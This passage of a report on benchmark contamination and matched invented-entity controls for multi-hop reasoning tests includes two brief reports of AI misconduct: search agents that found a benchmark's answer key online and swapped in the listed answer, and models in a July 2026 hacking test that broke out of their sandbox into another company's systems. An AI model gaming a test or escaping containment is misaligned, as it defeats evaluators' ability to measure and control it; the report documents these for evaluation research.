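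Models may also be able to skip some of the added steps. Another question asks which grain is used to brew sake, and a longer version describes sake as Japan's national drink and Japan by its flag. Astra scored 100% on both, but a model that recognises the flag could go straight from Japan to rice without identifying sake. Subramani accepts that Astra may skip steps in some questions but thinks this is unlikely for most.

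Astra's design may explain part of the improvement. Press reports describe the model as a looped transformer, which runs its internal state through the same layers more than once. That would give it another chance to look up a fact after finding the bridge entity. Raschka, who reviewed the reports, notes that they may have misdescribed the technique, and that making a model larger also adds computation before each word.

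### Does a correct answer prove that the model worked through the steps?

A single correct answer doesn't prove that a model linked the facts, even for a rare combination. Its strength as evidence depends on how often shortcuts succeed. Suppose some shortcuts escape the SOCRATES filters and give GPT-4o the correct answer to 3% of the year questions on which it fails to link the facts. By the formula given earlier, its 5.7% composability would mean that it linked the facts on only 2.8% of all the year questions, so about half of its correct answers would come from shortcuts. On country questions, more than 90% of its correct answers would still come from linking the facts even if the shortcut rate were 30%.

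The shortcut rate is hard to measure because filters compare names in public text. They can miss private documents and synthetic training data generated from a knowledge graph, which could directly state any combination of facts. Yang and colleagues consider synthetic data an unlikely explanation because the models did much worse without written steps.

To avoid relying on a substitute for the training data, they also examined OLMo 7B, whose training text is fully public. They found 110 questions for which the model could recall both facts at some point in training, it never seemed to be guessing, and the first entity and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. The model answered 13 of these correctly at some point, 12 of them only after learning both single facts, as it would have to if it were combining them. But the researchers tested 557 saved versions of the model, which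 gave it many chances to answer correctly by luck.

The internal process may also differ from the steps a person would write down. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models break a multi-hop question into single hops or represent the combined relation directly. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found internal pathways for two-hop reasoning alongside pathways for shortcuts, so both could contribute to the same correct answer.

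Assigning the first fact at random gives stronger evidence, because existing text then can't connect the starting point to the answer. Suppose a tester picks Nadia's favourite programming language at random and teaches that fact to one copy of the model, then does the same with a different language for another copy. Each copy should name the creator of the language it was given as her favourite. Accuracy above that of randomly shuffled answers would show that the model is using the new fact, though it could still reach the creator's name without representing the language as a separate step.

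## Using invented entities as a matched control

Testers often compare a model's scores on old and new facts, or on common and rare ones. The two sets contain different questions, so one may simply be harder. This may be a problem with the 2021 and 2025 questions in *LIVESEARCHBENCH*.

A matched control removes the difference in difficulty by having the tester ask each question twice, once about real entities and once about invented ones, with everything else kept the same. "Who coaches the team that Lionel Messi plays for?" might become "Who coaches the team that Corvin Aldane plays for?", and the documents about Aldane, his club and its coach would use the same sentences as the originals with the names changed. Both versions need the same two steps, but the model has no memorised facts about Aldane. Balesni and colleagues trained invented facts into a model's weights, whereas here the model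 reads them in documents.

### How SynthWorlds builds two matching worlds

Gu and colleagues automated this design in SynthWorlds, which consists of two collections of 6,290 encyclopedia-style pages. One collection uses real names and the other uses invented ones. The program works as follows:

1. Sample connected triplets from a January 2025 copy of Wikidata, starting from popular Wikipedia subjects and following links outwards.
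2. Give every named entity an invented name and move every date forward by 39 years.
3. Have a language model write a page about each invented entity from its triplets.
4. Put the real names and dates back to produce the matching real page.
5. Write multi-hop questions about the invented world, then swap in the real names.

The first step needs some care because a few relations, such as "instance of", dominate Wikidata. If *n*<sub>*r*</sub> is the number of available triplets with relation *r*, the program picks that relation with probability:

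*P*(*r*) = *n*<sub>*r*</sub><sup>0.4</sup> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *n*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>0.4</sup>

A relation with 100 triplets is then about 6 times as likely to be picked as a relation with one, instead of 100 times.

The invented names must be consistent with one another. Vancouver becomes Metronis, so George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, becomes Altheon Metronis. A university's new name must still sound like the name of a university. The names also must not hint at the originals, which rules out "Torioka" for Tokyo because it still sounds Japanese. The program leaves out populations and heights because a figure such as 8,848 metres would identify Everest.

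The invented page is written first because a model writing about Austria might add something it remembers about Vienna, whereas it has no remembered facts to add about an invented country. In one finished pair, the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn on 15 January 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood on 15 January 1974.

To catch pages that still gave away their subject, the researchers told GPT-5-mini that each page described a real entity in disguise and asked it to name the entity. They discarded every page for which it guessed correctly. They also removed pages with clues in ordinary words, because the program renames only capitalised names. For example, a page saying that einsteinium is named after a certain scientist would still identify Albert Einstein.

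The finished set has 1,200 pairs of questions, each requiring two to four facts from different pages. One question asks which organisation employs Johann Bernoulli's doctoral student and has Alexander Todd's doctoral advisor as a member (the Russian Academy of Sciences). A researcher checked 30 pairs and found no faults, but a set with 5% faulty pairs would pass such a check about one time in five. One published real-world question asks when someone began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the program failed to convert back.

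### The knowledge advantage gap

Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as a model's score in the real world minus its score in the invented one:

KA = *P*<sub>R</sub> − *P*<sub>S</sub>

The table gives F1 scores for two models. Without documents, GPT-5-mini scored 21.6 on the real questions and 0.2 on the invented ones, a gap of 21.4 points. In the last row, each model received ten documents, made up of the gold documents and irrelevant ones.

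| Condition | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Alternating search and reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| Gold documents | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

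The closed-book scores near zero show that models can't guess the invented answers. The 21.6 on real questions is harder to interpret, because a model could benefit from real names either by recalling whole answers or by remembering single facts and linking them. The gap between the scores measures how much a model's knowledge helps but doesn't separate these two uses of that knowledge.

With gold documents, the models did as well or better in the invented world. GPT-5-mini's two-point difference could be chance, but two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, scored 10.3 and 9.2 points higher there. The researchers attribute this to remembered facts distracting the models from the documents. Scoring may also contribute, since a model might be marked wrong for writing "Bombay" when the stored answer is "Mumbai", or for giving a true answer that the documents don't mention.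 In the invented world, Mumbai is called Crescendo, which has no alternative name and no known facts outside the documents.

Under either explanation, these models could link facts about entities absent from their training data. This is good evidence that their multi-hop reasoning over documents doesn't depend on memorised answers.

Much of the gap in the two search conditions comes from how many of the needed pages the search found. With one search, the top five results contained 56% of them in the real world and 45% in the invented one. The search system used GPT-5-mini to index the pages, so familiar names may have helped it too.

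Knowledge also helps a model decide where to look. In a second task, a model had to get from one page to another by clicking links, for example from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds. A model that knows both men are Canadian can head for Canadian pages. GPT-5-mini reached the target 52.3% of the time in the real world but 30.6% in the invented one, even though it could read every page it visited. In 35% of its steps in the real world, its written reasoning mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page.

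Training can change the gap. Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, trained small models to search for answers, using either real questions or questions about invented people. Qwen2.5-3B's gap on SynthWorlds was 8 points before training, 11 after training on real questions and about 0 after training on questions about invented people. The latter training didn't close the gap for Phi-4-mini, which went from 7.0 to 8.4 points, a change small enough to be noise.

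### MemoReason

The real pages in SynthWorlds were written from lists of facts, whereas *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing text. It uses the introductions of 100 documents, mostly Wikipedia articles on famous subjects such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, with 12 questions about each. It also includes ten invented versions of every document, which turn the 1,200 real questions into 12,000 invented ones. Nine models answered the questions, given the relevant document each time.

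The researchers replaced numbers and dates as well as names, under rules that kept each document consistent. If an article reports nine injured and five dead among fourteen casualties, the invented figures must also add up. A language model drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the question–answer pairs needed human changes, which suggests that fully automating the process would be risky.

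Some answers change when the names and numbers change, some stay the same, and some questions have no answer in the document. On reasoning questions with changed answers, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the invented version. The largest drop on any question type was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on questions that required inference other than arithmetic or dates. The drops were smaller across all questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model tested, going from 95.7% to 92.3%.

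Most of the drop in scores seems to come from reading an unfamiliar document rather than from reasoning about it. When the answers changed, scores fell by an average of 5.5 points across the nine models on questions that only require finding a fact stated in the document, compared with 7.2 points on reasoning questions. The need to reason therefore adds perhaps a couple of points to the loss, although the researchers describe the whole effect as one of familiarity on reasoning.

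More reasoning didn't remove the gap either. For GPT-OSS-20B, which SynthWorlds also tested, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium improved scores on both versions, but the gap widened from 3.1 to 4.4 points.

### Were the models recalling the real answers?

The drop may occur because models ignore the document and answer from memory, which gives the correct answer for the real version but not for the invented one. Tighidet and colleagues tested this by checking whether the wrong answers in the invented version matched the correct answers in the real one.

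For example, in one invented document, Velanthor was liberated in 1938 and its current system of government dates from 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two. Velanthor is evidently France, which was liberated in 1944 and has had its Fifth Republic since 1958. The correct answer is 11, and a model relying on French history would answer 14. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9, so simple recall can't explain its mistake.

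By the researchers' measure, only 1.0–3.2% of wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real answer. The true share may be higher, because the measure appears to average over all questions, counting zero for each one the model never got wrong. The published figures still limit how high it can be. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 2.0% over 300 questions is equivalent to six questions on which every wrong answer matched. Each question has ten invented versions, so at most 60 of Claude's 325 wrong answers (about 19%) can have matched. The limits for the other eight models are lower.

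Removing the names also makes recall less likely, since the question no longer mentions France. The researchers therefore ran a second test that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. Models answering from memory should often have given the old answers. The four models tested still did so only 2.0–3.2% of the time, although the same calculation allows up to 28% for Claude.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that models usually skip the document and repeat a stored answer. They don't rule out subtler uses of memory. A model that took "1949" from the document but used a memorised date of 1944 for the liberation would answer 5, which the test counts as an ordinary mistake. Memory could also help a model by confirming the facts in the real version. Losing that help would lower its score on the invented version without producing any memorised answers.

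### Why the two studies point in different directions

When given the right documents, gpt-oss-120b scored 9.2 points higher on invented entities than on real ones in SynthWorlds, but 3.4 points lower in MemoReason. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the tests.

One likely reason is that models have probably read the Wikipedia introductions in MemoReason many times during training, whereas both versions of each SynthWorlds page were new to them. Part of the drop in MemoReason may therefore come from losing familiar sentences as well as familiar facts. Rewording the real documents without changing any facts would test this. If scores on the real version fell towards those on the invented version, familiar wording would be part of the explanation.

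The changed numbers may matter too. Tighidet and colleagues tested each kind of replacement separately on questions whose answers stayed the same. Replacing only the names lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score by 3.8 points, while replacing only the numbers and dates made little difference (0.6 points). Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score fell 4.5 points when the numbers and dates changed. It fell 1.7 points when the names changed, which is small enough to be chance. A single figure for "familiarity" does not show these differences between models.

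### CofCA and the problem of unmatched questions

*CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from AntiLeakBench's) made a similar comparison earlier, but without matching the questions. The team used a language model to rewrite 300 Wikipedia passages with changed names and phrases. They then wrote 900 new questions about the rewritten passages and compared scores on these with scores on 900 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

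| Questions | GPT-4, exact match |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 69.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 59.7% |
| MuSiQue | 57.3% |
| CofCA, two hops | 53.1% |
| CofCA, three hops | 44.5% |
| CofCA, four hops | 42.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that scores on the older benchmarks are inflated, possibly because models have memorised the material. Tighidet and colleagues object that the whole gap could come from using different questions. The table supports this objection, since GPT-4 scored 12.6 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA even though both are about real entities. That difference is three-quarters of the 16.8-point gap between HotpotQA and CofCA's two-hop questions.

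The CofCA study also includes a fairer test, whose results this criticism doesn't fully explain. The researchers tested models on another 300 HotpotQA passages before and after rewriting them. GPT-4's score fell from 71.4% to 65.6% when the names and phrases changed, and to 63.5% when translation into Chinese and back changed the wording as well. The total fall of 7.9 points is less than half of the headline gap. The test still isn't a true matched control, because the questions apparently changed along with the passages. The extra loss after translation could mean that familiar wording helps, or that translation made some passages less clear.

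### Invented worlds without a real version

Other benchmarks use invented material but have no real version to compare it with. *ALCUNA* (2023) tests models on artificial organisms, built from the classes, attributes and connections in a biological knowledge base. The method could work for other subjects, but *ALCUNA* applies it only to biology.

*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses invented news. GPT-4o wrote 15 timelines of ten events each, along with articles and questions about them. A model asked to invent a scandal might retell a real one with new names, so the researchers had GPT-4o propose several mutually incompatible next events at each point in a timeline and picked one at random.

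Invented news also makes guessing easy to detect. If researchers withhold an article that contains a necessary fact, the right response is "unanswerable". A model that still picks the original answer must be guessing, since it can't know the missing fact from anywhere else, whereas it might have remembered a fact from real news. Glockner and colleagues found that models often took such shortcuts.

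During quality control, the researchers removed the 42.5% of questions that GPT-4o had written but couldn't answer from the facts it had chosen for them. Some may have been valid but difficult, so the remaining set is probably easier than the original.

Without a real version, testers can't tell whether a low score reflects difficulty or unfamiliarity. The five benchmarks compare as follows:

| Benchmark | What is invented | What the tester can compare it with |
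|---|---|---|
| ALCUNA | Organisms | No matched real version |
| NeoQA | News events | No matched real version |
| CofCA | Details in Wikipedia passages | Mainly different questions about real entities |
| SynthWorlds | Names and dates | The same questions, with newly written real pages |
| MemoReason | Names, numbers and dates | The same questions, with the original text |

### What else renaming changes

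A matched control works only if familiarity is the only difference. Odd names could themselves cause errors, because a model may split "Yardley Raleth Quor" into several unusual pieces and confuse it with other invented names. The gold-document results in SynthWorlds suggest that this isn't a serious problem when the model only has to read. It may matter more in a search, where the system has to match names across thousands of pages.

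Real names also carry information that the invented ones lose. Silverberg won the Hugo Award for Best Novella and the Locus Award for Best Fantasy Novel, while Quor won "The Storyteller's Legacy" and "The Literary Lantern". From the real names, but not the invented ones, a reader can infer what kind of book each award is for and that the "Locus Award for Best Novella" belongs with the other Locus award. Some of the gap in searching and clicking may therefore come from less informative names, in which case the gap would overstate the effect of memory.

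Builders can reduce this problem by keeping the descriptive parts of a name, as in "Halden Award for Best Novella". They can also check whether scores change across several sets of names. MemoReason provides ten versions of each document, which allows this check and limits the effect of any one name on the result.

The opposite problem is that a model may recognise the real entity behind an invented one. Anyone who knows French history can identify France from the description of Velanthor's government. SynthWorlds shifts all years by the same amount, which preserves the intervals between them. Crescendo, its counterpart to Mumbai, belonged to one state from 28 June 1897 until 14 August 1986, exactly 39 years after Mumbai's dates under the British Raj. Tighidet and colleagues softened some descriptions that would identify their subject, such as "the greatest sprinter". If a model recognises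 the original, its knowledge may help it in both versions, which would make the measured gap too small. Recognition could also make the invented version harder if the changed details contradict what the model remembers.

Invented worlds can also be much simpler than the real one. Kabra and colleagues used worlds in which people have relatives, friends, jobs and hobbies, and a program writes every article from templates. A high score on these articles would be little evidence that a model can read a newspaper. But the worlds were surprisingly useful for training. Qwen2.5-3B's F1 score on HotpotQA rose from 40.1 to 60.9 after training on them. Training on real questions gave a higher average score on the three older Wikipedia benchmarks, 56.7 compared with 52.2 for the invented worlds.

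Models can find shortcuts in simple invented worlds too. When the researchers added conditions such as a person's hobby to the questions, models learned to paste the whole question into the search box. The search found the right article from the rare details, so the models no longer had to break the question into steps.

SynthWorlds is more realistic because it keeps Wikidata's network of links, with 354 kinds of relation. But its pages are tidy summaries that never contradict each other, so its gold-document scores probably overestimate how well the same models would combine facts from ordinary web pages.

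### When real new facts are the better choice

Testing whether a model can find current information with a live search engine requires real new facts, because invented people have no web pages. Real new facts are also needed to test whether a model will give up an outdated answer, as AntiLeakBench requires, because a model has no outdated information about an invented person such as Yardley Raleth Quor.

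Questions about new facts also mix known and unknown information, like the questions people actually ask. A question about Messi's latest coach, for example, combines a new appointment with a player and a club that the model already knows. The model knows none of the names in a fully invented world, so questions about that world test reasoning more cleanly but are less realistic.

The drawback of testing models on new facts is that the facts don't stay new. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes without any documents, and it did much better on the older quizzes, which its training data probably covered. To compare models released years apart, a benchmark builder would have to keep replacing the questions, and the comparison would no longer be matched.

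The two approaches work well together. For example, renaming the entities in AntiLeakBench's questions and articles would provide the missing baseline for interpreting Mistral-Nemo's fall from 91.0% to 85.5% after its cutoff. If the model scored 89% on both the pre-cutoff and post-cutoff questions after renaming, memory would have added 2 points before the cutoff, and outdated answers would have lowered the score by 3.5 points after it. If its scores on the two renamed sets differed, one set would be harder than the other, regardless of what the model remembers.

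## Contamination after a benchmark is published

A benchmark of new facts is least contaminated on the day of its release. After that, developers train later models on text that mentions the facts, and perhaps on the published questions. A model with web access may also find the answers online during the test. All three raise the score, but under different conditions, so a tester can often distinguish them.

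| What happened | Closed book, published questions | Closed book, reworded questions about the same facts | With search, published questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned the facts | Higher | Higher | Somewhat higher |
| The model learned the questions | Higher | Little change | Higher |
| The model finds the answer key online | No change | No change | Higher, until the tester blocks the site |

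The reworded questions should run in the same direction as the originals, since models often recall a fact in one direction only.

### When the new facts stop being new

The new facts in MINTQA-ti entered Wikidata between June 2021 and 5 June 2024. The table compares that window and those of two later benchmarks with developers' stated cutoffs. *LIVESEARCHBENCH*'s newer batch ends in August 2025. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 human-written search questions. Each depends on a fact from the 90 days before the set was built, so its window probably ends around May 2026.

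| Model | Stated cutoff | MINTQA-ti | *LIVESEARCHBENCH*, 2025 batch | *LiveBrowseComp* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | Part | None | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | All | Nearly all | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | All | All | Most |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | All | All | All |

The dates for the two older Claude models come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the June 2026 date from Anthropic's *Models overview*, and the Astra date from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic also gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. All of these current models could therefore have learned every new fact in MINTQA-ti. Stated cutoffs are approximate, but these leave a margin of almost two years.

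*LiveBrowseComp* became vulnerable to contamination much sooner. It tested 11 models in spring 2026, and all scored below 2% without search. By October, Anthropic was offering models whose training data could cover the whole period its questions draw on.

A model that could have learned a fact may still not know it. GPT-4o did badly even on MINTQA-ti's one-hop questions, although most of the window fell before its cutoff. Testers therefore have to measure what each new model knows, and one-hop questions reveal this sooner than multi-hop questions. If a model has learned a share *f* of the new facts, independently of one another, and links facts perfectly, its closed-book score is *f* on one-hop questions and *f*<sup>2</sup> on two-hop questions made only of new facts. If *f* rises from 5% to 30%, the two-hop score rises from about 0% to 9%. A tester who looked only at two-hop questions might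 attribute the 9% to lucky guesses, even though the model knew 30% of the facts.

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 hard search questions that OpenAI published in 2025. *LiveBrowseComp* reports results for models that had no search tools and four attempts per question. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right at least once. Four attempts raise the chance of a lucky guess, but BrowseComp answers are hard to guess. The paper notes that such a score doesn't require leaked questions, since a model with broad enough knowledge can answer a question it has never seen.

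### Published questions in the training data

MINTQA (He et al.) and AntiLeakBench (Wu et al.) are both publicly available on GitHub, along with their answers and sub-questions. Developers who collect training text from the web may accidentally pick up these files.

Some recent models have evidently been trained on test files. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have not yet been trained further to become assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their correct answers, although none of them appeared in the prompt. It also reproduced a typing error ("examble") from one of the original questions.

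The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer. ERNIE reproduced in full 96.3% of the questions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

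That reversal doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four, because the adjusted score counts every leaked question as wrong, even if the model could have solved it without the leak. The published figures allow a fairer calculation. Dividing the adjusted score by the share of questions that did not leak gives the model's accuracy on those questions.

| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Leaked | Ordinary score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
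|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | About 86% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | About 97% |
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it never recited as on those it did. It may have been able to solve most of the test without memorising it, or it may have memorised those questions too and the probe did not detect this. Either way, its score on a published test is weak evidence of what it can do on a new one.

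None of the 20 benchmarks is a multi-hop set built from new or rare facts, so the leak rates can't be applied to MINTQA or AntiLeakBench. HumanEval and GSM8K are among the most copied test sets. TriviaQA is also well known, but its leak rate was at most 0.3% for all four models.

The recitation test also needs adjusting for questions made from templates. The researchers set aside the results for WinoGrande, whose sentences come in near-identical pairs, because a model shown one sentence can often produce the other without having seen it. The same problem arises with AntiLeakBench, where a model that has seen a few questions of the form "What sports team is … a member of?" can write another, and answer it correctly if it knows some football. Better evidence would be a model reproducing details it couldn't infer from knowledge of the world, such as the order of the questions in the file or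 a mistake made when the questions were written. Errors copied from Wikidata are less useful, since a model may have been trained on Wikidata as well.

### Answer keys on the web

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, checked whether three search agents from the company Perplexity retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face. In some cases the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had found the dataset, then replaced its own answer with the listed one.

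In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination beyond Hugging Face. They ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions and had a language model judge whether the pages Tongyi read revealed the answer. The table gives the share of questions affected in each study, with Tongyi's shares calculated from the published counts.

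| Benchmark | Agent | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Perplexity's three agents | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Perplexity's three agents | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Perplexity's three agents | 1.9–4.2% |
| MedMCQA | Tongyi DeepResearch | 24.3% |
| MedQA | Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.7% |
| MedQA, sample of 100 | Gemini Deep Research | 60% |
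| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.0% |

MedMCQA's share is probably so high because exam-preparation sites have republished its questions for years. The two MedQA rows differ by a factor of more than 20, so the share depends on the agent at least as much as on the benchmark. A benchmark builder therefore can't publish a single figure that applies to every agent.

Han and colleagues tested whether the copies changed the scores by blocking Hugging Face and asking the affected questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. This is better evidence than comparing affected questions with unaffected ones, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. If the drop is in percentage points, it lowers the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point (3.4% of 15), which could still matter when two leading models are close together.

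Some of the drop may come from worse search results rather than lost answer keys. In another *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, models searched a collection from which the researchers had removed every useful document. On average, they answered 6.2% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without search. Poor search results can evidently lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise have given. Han and colleagues made a much milder change by blocking one site, so this effect was probably small in their experiment.

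Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores on the medical subset of Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. This evidence is weak because the 4% matches the difference between Tongyi's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 for which no suspicious link turned up (20.8%), and those 77 may be harder. The agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two percentage points.

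In a more extreme case from July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and got into another company's systems. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, report that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. The incident shows that cutting off network access can fail against a capable enough model. However, the testers had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, and one incident can't show how common such behaviour is.

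It isn't obvious whether Wikidata counts as an answer key for questions built from it. Wikidata lists both Messi's club and the club's coach, so an agent could get the coach's name with a single database query. That is fine if the test measures search, but if it measures linking facts from separate documents, the database does the linking, and the tester should block Wikidata along with the sites that host the benchmark.

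### Remedies and their costs

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedy fails to prevent it. One of their main conclusions is that keeping the questions private prevents only the contamination that occurs when the questions themselves get into training data. The facts behind private questions still appear in the news, and later models learn them.

| Remedy | Learned facts | Learned questions | Answer keys online | Main cost |
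|---|---|---|---|---|
| New edition from a fresh snapshot | Stops them until cutoffs catch up | Stops them until release | Stops them until release | Scores are hard to compare with the last edition |
| Private questions | No effect | Stops most | Stops most | Outsiders can't check the labels |
| Code released without the files | No effect | Reduces them | Reduces them | Anyone can recreate the files and post them |
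| Marker string | No effect | Works if developers filter for it | No effect | Almost none |
| Blocked sites | No effect | No effect | Stops known copies | May hide genuine evidence |

**Regeneration** is the only remedy in the table that deals with learned facts. Wu and colleagues can make a new edition without human work by downloading the latest Wikidata dump and rerunning their program. Their annotators approved a sample of the first edition, but nobody would check the new one, so it could contain unnoticed mistakes. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* is also automated, but five researchers reviewed its 600 questions, and a new edition would need the same review to be trusted as much.

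Keeping questions private prevents outsiders from checking the answers. Outside auditors found many wrong answers in a large number of published question sets, which they could do only because the sets were public. Private questions also don't stay fully private, because a tester has to send them to a company's servers to test its models.

The tester who built the set of questions about sums of two facts, such as an element's atomic number plus someone's age at death, published the code that generates the questions but left out the data files and asked users not to post them. This keeps ready-made answers away from web crawlers while letting others repeat the experiment. The arrangement depends on everyone's cooperation. It works better for benchmarks built from templates, because a program that fills in templates will produce the same questions from the same Wikidata snapshot, provided the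 builder records exactly which snapshot it was, as the *LIVESEARCHBENCH* team does. MINTQA's questions came from GPT-4o, which may word them differently the next time.

A canary, or marker string, is a unique run of characters that benchmark builders put in every file so that model developers can filter the file out of their training data. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with the canary removed. Both benchmarks also require users to request access on Hugging Face, but people with access uploaded public copies.

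Tests for memorised questions can show that a benchmark is no longer safe to use, though they don't prevent contamination. They work best on base models whose weights are public. If a model runs only on a company's servers, a tester may be unable to rule out leaked questions. Angulo and colleagues recommend reporting "unknown" in such cases.

Tests of new facts that allow web search can also hide pages published after the benchmark's release. When Han and colleagues did this with Perplexity's date filter, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. The filter relies on dates supplied with the pages, so it can miss undated copies. For a benchmark like MINTQA-ti, such a filter would hide the answer key but keep the earlier articles that reported the facts. It would also keep the labels from going out of date, because the model would be searching the web as it stood when the builders recorded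 the answers. However, the test would no longer measure whether a model can find current information.

### Have the live benchmarks been updated?

Benchmarks designed for regular updates have not always received them. In their 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues noted that two earlier ones, RealTimeQA and KoLA, had barely been updated recently. Their own published results come from a single snapshot, of August 2024. The *LIVESEARCHBENCH* team promised a continually updating resource and later released a larger set of 1,000 questions, but one new version does not establish a regular schedule. MINTQA's builders made no such promise and don't appear to have replaced any of its questions.

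Published reports of benchmark scores seldom address whether the test has been regenerated. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents that report or discuss evaluations, and fewer than a quarter of the documents in any group addressed it. The coders often disagreed, so the exact share is uncertain.

Automation makes new questions easy to produce, but someone still has to check them and rerun the older models on them. Without those reruns, scores on a new edition have no baseline.

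### Comparing scores from two editions

If one model scores 75% on the 2025 edition of a benchmark and another scores 70% on the 2026 edition, the second may still be the better model. The new questions may involve more obscure entities or contain more wrong labels, and search engines may not yet have indexed the pages that answer them. Chance also matters, because at scores around 25% the difference between two editions of 300 questions each has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

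*LiveBrowseComp* compared the difficulty of the old and new questions by having people attempt both. They solved 30% of BrowseComp and 31% of *LiveBrowseComp* in similar amounts of time, which is good evidence that the sets are about equally hard for a person with a search engine. All 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new set, which the paper attributes to the loss of remembered answers. This explanation is plausible, but the newer pages may also have been harder to reach with the models' search tools than with an ordinary browser.

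*LiveBrowseComp* also claims that model rankings on BrowseComp no longer reliably predict rankings on the new benchmark, which slightly overstates the evidence. The rank correlation between the two was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. That is not much of a difference with 11 models.

Paying people to solve hard questions for every edition is expensive. Rerunning the same models is cheaper, and a builder could proceed as follows:

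1. Choose two or three open-weight models released before the earliest fact in the first edition. Keep copies of their weights, the prompts and the scoring program.
2. Run these reference models on every edition with gold documents. They have learned none of the new facts in any edition, so a change in their scores mostly reflects the questions.
3. Store a start date with each fact and report accuracy in batches of two or three months, as Wu and colleagues do. Anyone testing a later model can then leave out the batches that its training data might cover.
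4. Before testing a new model, ask it the single hops closed-book. If it does clearly better than the reference models, it has probably learned some of the facts.
5. In runs with search, save every page the model reads and look for the text of the questions. Ask the affected questions again with those sites blocked.

Running the same models on both editions is not enough. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* did so with its two batches, but its models had probably been trained on many of the 2021 facts.

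Suppose the reference model scores 70% on the 2025 edition and 62% on the 2026 edition:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 62% |
| Model A | 82% | Not tested |
| Model B | Not tested | 80% |
| Lead over the reference model | 12 points | 18 points |

Model B has the lower score but the larger lead, so it is probably the better model. With 300 questions in each edition, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the six-point difference between the leads has a standard error of up to about 5 points. If Model A is still available, running it on the 2026 edition would give a more reliable comparison.
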